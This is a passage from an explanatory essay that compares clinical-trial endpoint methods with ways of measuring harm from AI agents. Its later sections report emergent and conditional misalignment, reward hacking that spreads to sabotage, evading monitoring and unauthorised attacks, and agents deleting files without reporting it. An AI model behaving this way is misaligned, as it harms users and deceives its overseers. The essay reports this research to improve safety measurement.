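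A treatment may still improve a component that shows no significant effect, because serious events are rare. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* gives the example of EMPA-KIDNEY, where the composite of worsening kidney disease and cardiovascular death fell by 28%. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death alone was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.19, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. In FLOW, another kidney trial, the composite fell by 24% and cardiovascular deaths by 29%.

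*The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management* summarises three conditions that Victor Montori and colleagues proposed in 2005 for a trustworthy composite: its components should matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to treatment. Ferreira-González and colleagues had enough data to assess 84 composites, and only 14% of these had components that were similar in both importance and response.

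### Non-fatal heart attacks and survival

A treatment that prevents heart attacks does not necessarily prolong life, though people often assume it does. In *Assessment of Nonfatal Myocardial Infarction as a Surrogate*, O'Fee, Deych and colleagues (2021) analysed 144 trials with 1.2 million patients. They required an R² of at least 0.8 to accept non-fatal heart attacks as a trial-level surrogate for death. The R² was 0.02 for death from any cause (95% CI 0.00 to 0.08) and 0.11 for cardiovascular death (95% CI 0.02 to 0.27).

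Trials with few deaths may have lowered R², as measurement error did in Schultzberg's support example. But in trials that followed patients for at least six years, R² was still 0.30 (95% CI 0.01 to 0.55), far below 0.8.

In the early 1990s, according to EBSCO, a publisher of medical reference material, the cardiologist Eugene Braunwald and colleagues first argued for counting non-fatal heart attacks. They wanted to count them only in small preliminary trials, then confirm promising treatments in larger trials that did not count them. Later investigators counted them in the large trials too.

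Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Positive outcome trials driven by reduction in nonfatal myocardial infarction*, found that two such trials of intensive cholesterol lowering supported 60 guideline recommendations, 45% of them in the strongest class. When they pooled three major trials and removed non-fatal heart attacks from the composite, the relative risk was 0.94 (95% CI 0.88 to 1.01), so the benefit was no longer statistically significant.

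Removing the component that improved most will weaken almost any composite, and 0.94 is still in the direction of a benefit. A heart attack is also serious in itself, so preventing one helps even a patient who would have survived it. The meta-analysis by O'Fee and colleagues undermines only the further claim that such a patient will live longer.

### The Women's Health Initiative's global index

Hormone therapy after menopause may affect many diseases, lowering the risk of some and raising the risk of others. Observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones had 40 to 50% less heart disease, but that the hormones might also cause breast cancer. In the 1990s the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, randomised 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002), by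 the programme's writing group, reports the results.

The investigators thought that total mortality might be too insensitive to measure the overall effect on health. They built a global index from seven diseases that earlier evidence suggested hormones could affect, plus death from any other cause. Each woman counted once, at the first of these events. An independent committee compared the two groups every six months on the index and on each component.

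| Component | Hazard ratio | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 2.13 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 5 fewer |
| Cancer of the womb lining | 0.83 | Not reported |
| Death from other causes | 0.92 | Not reported |
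| Global index | 1.15 (95% CI 1.03 to 1.28) | 19 more |

The committee recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. Breast cancer had crossed its preset threshold for harm, and the index supported the view that the risks outweighed the benefits. Over that time, the hormones harmed about one woman in 100 on balance.

A count of deaths would not have shown this. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.98 (95% CI 0.82 to 1.18), with 231 deaths on hormones and 218 on placebo. The index's components totaled 1,485 events, although some women had more than one.

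The index has the usual fault of a composite, because it counts a broken hip as much as a death. In this trial, however, the equal weights probably did not change the conclusion. The reported harms add up to 31 extra events and the reported benefits to 11 fewer, so the two would balance only if each event prevented counted nearly three times as much as each extra event.

A more serious limitation is that the investigators had to predict which diseases the hormones might affect. If the hormones caused an illness not on the list, the index would count it only when someone died of it. The index also left out relief from hot flushes, a reason many women take hormones.

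### The win ratio

Most composites count only each patient's first event. A patient who goes into hospital in March and dies in June counts as a hospital admission, and the death has no further effect on the result. The win ratio, which statisticians introduced in 2012, looks at the worst outcome first. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, explain the method, which in its simplest form has five steps:

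1. Rank the outcomes by seriousness, with death above hospital admission.
2. Pair every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group.
3. In each pair, check for deaths during the time when both patients were under observation. If either died, the one who lived longer wins.
4. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. If neither went into hospital, the pair is tied.
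5. Divide the number of pairs that the treated patient won by the number that the control patient won.

Dayan and colleagues show the difference this makes with an invented trial of 91 patients in each group. In the control group, 49 go into hospital during the first 50 days and nobody dies. In the treatment group, 49 die after day 100. An ordinary analysis of time to first event gives a hazard ratio of 0.68 in favour of the treatment, because the control group's events come earlier.

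If everyone is followed for the same length of time, the win ratio gives the opposite result. The 49 treated patients who died lose to all 91 controls, for 4,459 losses. The 42 treated patients who stayed well beat the 49 controls who were hospitalized, for 2,058 wins, and tie with the other 42. The win ratio is 2,058 ÷ 4,459, or 0.46, so the treatment loses more than twice as often as it wins.

In the PARTNER trial, doctors replaced a narrowed heart valve through a catheter in patients who could not have surgery. Each group had 179 patients, which gave 32,041 pairs. Of the 144 deaths, 61 came after a hospital admission, so an analysis of first events would have ignored them. The win ratio was 1.87 (95% CI 1.35 to 2.54). Pocock and colleagues recommend also reporting the win difference, which is the percentage of pairs won minus the percentage lost. It was 26.8 percentage points, of which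 18.6 came from deaths.

### A win ratio for AI agents

Developers could use the same method to compare AI agents, with harmful behaviour in place of death. Suppose two models each attempt a task three times. Model A solves it safely once, fails safely once, and solves it once while doing harm, perhaps by deleting a file without permission. Model B solves it safely once and fails safely twice.

Model A solves the task twice and model B once, so A scores higher on a benchmark that counts only solutions. The table gives A's result in each of the nine pairs when they are compared first on harm and then on whether the task was solved.

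| | B: safe, solved | B: safe, unsolved | B: safe, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, solved | Tie | Win | Win |
| A: safe, unsolved | Loss | Tie | Tie |
| A: harmful, solved | Loss | Loss | Loss |

Model A wins 2 pairs, loses 4 and ties 3, for a win ratio of 0.5. If only solving counted, it would win 4 pairs and lose 1. Three runs per model are far too few for a real comparison, since a single harmful run could easily be due to chance.

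When there are many tasks, developers should compare runs only within the same task and then add up the wins and losses. Otherwise, one model could win a pair because its task was easier. Trials can only approximate this matching, because two patients are never as alike as two attempts at one task. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011), an early description of the statistic of that name, paired patients with similar risks.

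### Averaging many benchmarks

AI developers and their customers more often rely on averages. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used one, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%.

An average can hide large differences between the scores it combines. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that the model Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The overall score would be a poor guide for somebody choosing a model for either purpose.

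Averages also let success offset harm, as a penalty for side effects does. In the example above, model A solved two-thirds of its runs and was safe in two-thirds, so it scores 67 out of 100 whatever the weights. Model B solved one-third of its runs and was safe in all of them. It scores 40 when safety has 10% of the weight, and it overtakes model A only when safety has more than half.

Harm has a much smaller weight than that in the Artificial Analysis index. One evaluation, AutomationBench-AA, tests whether agents can carry out office work across several business programs. Some of its checks are guardrails, conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one gets zero for the task, whatever else it achieved, but the evaluation makes up only 5% of the index.

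If a model that would otherwise score 60% on this evaluation broke a guardrail in a fifth of its tasks, it would lose about 12 points there but only 0.6 on the index. It could make up the loss by scoring 4 points higher on the main coding evaluation, which makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis presents the index as a measure of capability, so this is a problem only for people who treat it as a measure of overall quality.

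The stated weights also differ from each evaluation's actual influence on the ranking, because models' scores vary more on some evaluations than on others. An evaluation with a 5% weight can separate models by 3 points on the index if their scores on it range over 60 points, while one with a 15% weight can separate them by only 1.5 points if their scores range over 10. The evaluations on which models differ most can therefore dominate an average, much as frequent events dominate a composite endpoint.

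### Objections to ranking outcomes

A win ratio avoids assigning numerical weights to harms, but somebody still has to rank them. Most people would rank death as worse than a hospital admission. It is less obvious whether it is worse for an AI agent to leak a private file or to delete it. According to the DCRI summary, the experts at the Duke meeting discussed a method called Desirability of Outcome Ranking, which sorts outcomes into ordered categories using the views of patients and other people affected.

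Investigators can also change the order while a trial is running, as they did twice in ATTRibute-CM, a trial in a rare heart disease. In DAPA-MI, a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin after a heart attack, too few patients were dying or developing heart failure for the original endpoint to work. The investigators replaced it with a list of seven outcomes, with weight loss last. The win ratio was 1.34, mostly because of the weight loss, while the original endpoint showed no effect. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the result showed a meaningful benefit.

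Another difficulty is that the win ratio ignores ties. If a treatment wins 3 pairs in 100 and loses 2, the ratio is 1.5, which sounds impressive even though 95 pairs showed no difference. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists this among the method's fallacies. An alternative called the win odds counts each tie as half a win and half a loss, which gives 50.5 ÷ 49.5, or 1.02. Pocock and colleagues find the win odds unhelpful and prefer to report the win difference, here 1 percentage point, beside the win ratio.

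The method also ignores how large a difference is. A patient wins the pair whether they outlive the other patient by a day or by five years. For an AI agent, deleting one file would count the same as deleting a whole database unless the ranking separated them.

A win on the least important outcome also counts as much as a win on death. Most pairs tie on rare, serious outcomes, so the result depends largely on the minor ones. In TRILUMINATE, a trial of a repair for leaking heart valves, the win ratio was 1.48. The repair group's wins exceeded its losses by 0.8 points on death or valve surgery and by 14.4 points on a quality-of-life questionnaire, but fell short of them by 3.0 points on hospital admissions. The patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have affected their questionnaire answers.

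A model with rare, serious harms can therefore still win when harm is ranked first. Suppose model C does harm in 1% of runs, solves the task safely in 90% and fails safely in 9%. Model D never does harm and solves the task in 80%. Model C wins 18% of pairs because it solves the task where D fails. It loses 1% because it does harm and 7.2% because it fails safely where D solves the task. Its win ratio is about 2.2, and would be the same if the harm were the loss of a customer's entire database.

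To prevent this, developers need to count serious harm separately and set a limit on it. *Designing phase 3 sepsis trials* (Mebazaa, Laterre and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar approach in some acute heart failure trials, which use a composite to judge whether a treatment works and all-cause mortality to check its safety.

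## What could serve AI as an all-cause measure of harm

Heart failure trials can use all-cause mortality as a safety check because death, unusually for an endpoint, is at once unambiguous, easy to confirm, sensitive to every fatal cause and important in itself. It is also hard to fake, since a company can influence how doctors classify a death but not whether it happened.

No measure of harm from AI has all five. Sensitivity to unsuspected causes is especially hard to achieve, because training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves in unrelated situations.

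### Harm far from the training task

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazis and others gave dangerous medical advice.

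Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up from 2025, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model.

Training on bad advice can also cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on a reasoning model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models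 Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice with 168 prompts from outside those subjects. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned.

A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would probably have missed the problem in Betley and colleagues' model. Twenty varied questions would have been enough to reveal it, since a model that misbehaves 20% of the time has only about a 1% chance of answering all 20 well.

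Broad questions can also miss the harm. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed bad training examples with harmless ones, as might happen in ordinary training. They then asked questions with and without a cue that resembled the bad examples.

| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
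| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Format the answer as a piece of Python code | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | The same | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | Mention a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | Say that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

The last row shows that one of the original controls was not entirely harmless, at least for GPT-4.1.

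Repairs can also hide the problem. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it still gave them 0.41% of the time with the coding cue. The repair removed most of the harm, but a developer who repeated only the original test would have thought it removed all of it.

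Researchers chose the bad examples in these experiments deliberately, but Anthropic's study of November 2025 showed that reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and hide harmful goals. Anthropic reported that when the model was given some of the study's own programming to do, it tried to undermine the work 12% of the time. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming, so a test made only of conversations would have missed the remaining harm.

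Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, it cheated in almost every attempt, and its scores had risen on measures of misalignment, such as whether it would frame a colleague.

They also tried training the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. After learning to cheat, the model was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. A test of its stated beliefs would have wrongly suggested that the documents had worked, because after reading them the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view in debates.

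The harm from reward hacking is sometimes narrower. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause general misalignment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader.

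Developers have missed such behaviour in released models too. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes incidents in which agents attacked real systems outside the cybersecurity tests they were taking. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

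### Penalties on side effects

Some researchers have tried to build a general measure of harm into the objective by penalizing an agent for changing the world in ways its task did not require. With this approach, designers don't have to list every possible harm in advance.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It measures how much an agent's actions reduce its ability to bring about other states of the world:

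d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline, the state the world would be in without the agent's interference. N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to a state x, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. The formula gives the average loss of reachability across all states. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

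Researchers often test such penalties in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms divided into squares. Suppose a robot must cross a room of ten squares, one of which contains a vase that breaks if the robot enters. Going around the vase takes two extra steps, and each step lowers the robot's reward by 0.01. Without such a penalty, the robot breaks the vase because its reward depends only on speed.

The room has 19 possible states. The vase can be intact with the robot on any of the other nine squares, or broken with the robot on any of the ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, let R be 1 for every state the robot can still reach and 0 for the rest. Breaking the vase makes the nine intact states unreachable, so the penalty is 9/19, or about 0.47. The detour reduces the robot's reward by only 0.02, so the robot will go around the vase if β is above about 0.04, without anyone having to specify that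 vases matter.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed an alternative called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. If two auxiliary goals are each worth 0.9 with an intact vase and 0 without it, breaking the vase adds 1.8 to the penalty. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents more cautious in gridworlds.

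Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize a robot for the new options it gains by picking up a master key. Attainable utility preservation uses the absolute value of each change, so it would also penalize the robot for becoming more able to pursue the auxiliary goals. This discourages an agent from gathering power it doesn't need, but it also discourages harmless improvements.

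Both penalties require a baseline, and each obvious choice can cause bad behaviour:

| Baseline | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent prevents changes that other people want | A robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | A robot earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed |
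| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this moment | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself | A robot leaves a door open, and the wind later knocks over a vase |

A clinical trial observes its baseline in a control group, whereas these penalties require somebody to predict what would have happened otherwise. Laidlaw and colleagues use their base policy as the baseline, so they don't have to define "doing nothing". They also object that adding constraints to an objective just moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

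Side-effect penalties come closest to mortality in capturing harm from unsuspected causes, but they lack most of its other properties. Their values depend on the baseline, and calculating them is practical only where a program can estimate the consequences of each action. They can also count the loss of options that don't matter, as when baking bread permanently uses up flour. Conversely, a model that gives dangerous medical advice could cause great harm without changing any state the penalty covers. The penalty is also part of the objective, so training can produce behavior that gets around it, as when the robot puts the vase back on the belt.

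### Guardrails and non-inferiority margins

A guardrail metric is easier to apply because it needs only a list of outcomes that must not get much worse. The usual method is a non-inferiority test, in which investigators choose the largest acceptable harm, called the margin, before they see the results. A treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin.

A non-inferiority test is stricter than a finding of no significant harm. Suppose a drug trial records 20 heart attacks, ten in each of two equal groups. The trial shows no sign of harm, but the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs up to about 2.4, so the drug might more than double the risk. The drug would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.8, and its maker would have to collect more evidence. Too little data therefore counts against the drug instead of in its favour.

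The best-known use of such margins followed a dispute over rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. The FDA approved it in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% CI 3% to 98%). The trials had recorded only 158 heart attacks, so the estimate was uncertain, but it raised the possibility that the drug was causing one of the main complications of diabetes.

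In December 2008 the FDA told companies to rule out large cardiovascular risks before it would approve new diabetes drugs. The decision depended on the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of cardiovascular events:

| Upper limit before approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The company needed a large safety trial before approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial |
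| Below 1.3 | The company generally did not need a further trial |

The FDA also expected the estimated risk itself to be reassuring, so a drug could not pass simply because its interval ended at 1.79.

A trial needs far more events to meet a tighter margin. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, about 122 events give the trial a 90% chance of ruling out a relative risk of 1.8, but ruling out 1.3 with the same chance takes about 611. PIONEER-6, the smaller trial of oral semaglutide described earlier, had too few events to show a benefit, but its upper limit of 1.11 was below both margins.

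The rule led to many large trials. None found that another diabetes drug raised the risk of heart attacks, and several found benefits. In 2015, for instance, a trial of empagliflozin found 32% fewer deaths from any cause. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone itself in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a review of a large trial that had found no clear increase in heart attacks.

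In 2020 the FDA proposed replacing the fixed margins with a broader safety database. Companies would collect at least 4,000 patient-years of data on a drug, including enough older patients and people with kidney or heart disease. This would cost less than a large cardiovascular trial and might reveal other kinds of harm, but it would provide weaker evidence about heart attacks. Whether the 2008 rule was worth the expense is debatable. Its trials mostly found that new drugs didn't raise cardiovascular risk, but they also revealed benefits that companies might never have looked for.

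The main weakness of a guardrail is that it can miss harms it doesn't include, as a large trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin showed. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke together was 1.00 (95% CI 0.89 to 1.12), well inside the margin. But hospital admissions for heart failure, which the guardrail did not include, rose by 27%. The investigators found the increase only because they had recorded those admissions separately.

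### Spotify's rule for several metrics

Technology companies use guardrails in much the same way when they test changes to a product. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out Spotify's rule. The company should release a change only if the A/B test meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric improves significantly.
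2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric gets significantly worse.
4. No check on the experiment's quality fails, such as a check that the two groups are the intended sizes.

In their example, the success metric is the time people spend listening to music. The guardrail is time spent on podcasts, in case people merely switch from podcasts to music. The team also checks that the app doesn't crash for more users.

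The third condition is useful even for a metric that already has a guardrail, because a change can pass a non-inferiority test while making the metric significantly worse. If the margin is a 2% fall in podcast listening, a very large test could show a fall of between 0.5% and 1.5%, which is inside the margin but clearly a decline. The extra check protects users when a team has chosen a margin that is too generous.

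Success metrics and guardrails need different statistical corrections. A change can be released if it passes any one success metric, so each additional metric gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. Teams should therefore divide the significance level by the number of success metrics. A change must pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails does not make a harmful change more likely to pass, but it does make teams more likely to block a good change by mistake. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change will pass all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time.

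Schultzberg and colleagues simulated experiments with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. They aimed to release useful changes at least 80% of the time and useless ones at most 5% of the time. With independent metrics, the results were as follows:

| Correction | Useful changes released | Useless changes released |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 4.7% |
| Stricter significance levels only | 32.3% | 1.6% |
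| Spotify's method, which also raises power | 85.9% | 4.2% |

The uncorrected design seems safe in the last column only because it rejects almost everything. In one simulation with correlated metrics, it released useless changes 11.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for Spotify's method.

Each guardrail in this example needs about 97% power instead of 80%, which takes roughly twice as many users. Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams hesitate to make some metrics guardrails for this reason. If a team still considers those metrics when making its decision, leaving them out of the decision rule doesn't reduce the risk and makes it harder to control.

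Losses within the margin can also add up across releases. If each of ten successive updates lowers a metric by 0.9% and the margin is 1%, all ten could pass, but together they would lower it by nearly 9%. A team can prevent this by occasionally comparing the current product with a much older version.

Guardrails are reasonably unambiguous, and they take little work to track when a company already records the data. They are also harder to fake than a training reward, provided nobody trains the model on them. They vary in importance, since most people care less about podcast listening than about losing a file. Their main weakness is that they are insensitive to harm from causes nobody suspected. OpenAI had no guardrail for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, and a guardrail against insecure code would not have detected praise for Nazis.

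### Counting bad conduct

Testers can look for a wider range of harms by putting agents in many situations and counting how often they misbehave. The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

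| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences at the top, such as 0.8% against 1.1%, mean much less. The spread among Google's models suggests that the developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's result.

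The number of scenarios limits what the test can detect. Suppose an agent always cheats in one kind of situation that makes up 1% of its work, and never cheats elsewhere. A random selection of 25 scenarios would include that kind of situation only about 22% of the time. If the selection missed it, repeating each scenario would not help, because the agent would behave well every time. More runs do help detect occasional cheating, but a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs with no cheating to show that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

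Testing agents one at a time can miss another kind of harm, which is cheating that spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had worked, 94% of teammates cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

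Somebody also has to decide what counts as cheating. In its own tests, AISI uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI checked this monitor against cases people had identified, but treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) considers both human inspection and language-model judges potentially unreliable. The benchmark instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into each task, so that a program can check whether an agent took one. This makes the count less ambiguous, but it covers only the cheats the designers planted.

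Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores harder to fake, although a model may still behave better if it recognises a test. The scenarios are simulations or controlled environments, so testers can run thousands without hurting anybody.

The count is weakest on importance. Deleting another team's file is harmful, but many cheats in a test harm no one. The usual answer is that minor cheating is a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake, and a news report on the tracker makes this claim in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). That makes the cheating rate a surrogate endpoint, and the evidence that it predicts worse behaviour is mixed.

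Anthropic's studies support the warning, since models that learned to cheat also did worse things. But Jose and Stastny also trained models with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that presents cheating as acceptable during training. These models learned to cheat too, but their wider misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. The same amount of cheating can therefore accompany very different amounts of other harm, depending on how the model learned to cheat.

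Results on one kind of misconduct may not carry over to another either. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, but the low cheating rate alone does not show that it did. Gray Swan also measured Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), neither of which the cheating count covers.

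### Incidents and outcomes among users

Reports from users come from real work and can reveal harms that no tester imagined. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* published 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, drawn from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them by type and severity.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
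|---|---|---|
| Negligible, with no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, with irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, where an agent does more than the user asked, at 43.4%. Destructive actions made up 17.2% and reward hacking 6.0%. Reward hacking may be undercounted, because a successful cheat produces work that appears correct, so users are much less likely to notice it than a destructive action such as deleting a folder.

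The reports are also unverified, and the total depends heavily on what counts as an incident. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 because it is limited to cases where an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It classifies 25 of them as involving both deception and going beyond the agent's permitted task.

Even if the reports were accurate, they would not give a rate of harm without a count of the tasks agents performed. Suppose there are 300 incident reports about version A of a model and 100 about version B. If A completed 10 million tasks and B completed 1 million, B caused more than three times as many reported incidents per task. Users may also report more incidents after a news story, or once they have learned to spot them. Doctors faced a similar problem before CAST, when they had no control group to compare deaths with.

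A company can solve the denominator problem by running an A/B test. It could count events such as files restored from backup, payments reversed or accounts locked after a security breach. These events matter to people, and nobody has to determine what part the model played in them to count them.

In principle a company could even count deaths among its users, but the effect of a new version would usually be too diluted to detect unless it was catastrophic. Suppose 0.5% of users die each year and a new version causes one extra death per million. The company would need about 78 billion users in each group for 80% power, several times the world's population. If the version caused one extra death per 10,000 users, about 8 million people in each group would be enough, but the company would also need access to their death records and would have exposed millions of people to a lethal product.

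Unlike laboratory tests, outcomes among users are important in themselves and can reflect unsuspected causes. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and less serious outcomes are often ambiguous. They also miss harm to anyone outside the experiment. For example, a user may be satisfied with an agent that deleted another team's file to complete the user's task.

### A separate off-target count

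Since none of these measures covers everything, developers could borrow the idea of off-target mortality and count harm outside the problem a change was meant to address. After training a model to write better code, for example, they would compare the old and new versions on tasks unrelated to code.

Keeping this count separate matters because success on the target can hide harm elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop cheating on programming tasks, then tests both versions on 100 programming tasks and 900 others:

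| Tasks with misconduct | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (100 tasks) | 40 | 10 |
| Everything else (900 tasks) | 18 | 27 |
| Total | 58 | 37 |

The total falls by more than a third, even though misconduct outside programming rises by half, from 2% to 3%. A developer who saw only the total would think the new version was much safer and have no reason to investigate.

The rise from 18 to 27 could easily be chance, since a difference that large would occur almost one time in five if the versions were equally safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 2% to 3%, the developer would need about 3,800 off-target tasks for each version, a modest number for automated tests. The developer could make its standard explicit by setting a non-inferiority margin, such as releasing the new version only after ruling out a rise of more than 1 percentage point.

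Choosing the tasks is harder than the arithmetic. If developers pick them by imagining what could go wrong, the count becomes another list of guardrails. A random sample of real requests, with private details removed, would better reflect how people use the model. Developers should also add some tasks where agents work together and tasks that contain cues from the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved well without such cues. They should report these additions separately, because deliberately difficult cases would distort the estimated rate of harm in ordinary use.

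An off-target count would still need a judge to decide what counts as misconduct, and it would give a rude answer the same weight as a deleted database unless developers separated incidents by severity. It could have detected the original emergent misalignment with a few dozen questions, but it would still miss a harm that occurs once in a million tasks. To find harms that rare, developers would have to rely on incident reports and monitoring the model after release.

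## Where the comparison between trials and AI fails

AI systems can violate four assumptions that drug trials rely on. The drug doesn't change in response to how patients fare. It works the same way regardless of who is watching. One patient's bad reaction rarely makes another patient's more likely. And pharmacies later sell the same drug that the trial tested.

### Survival as a training target

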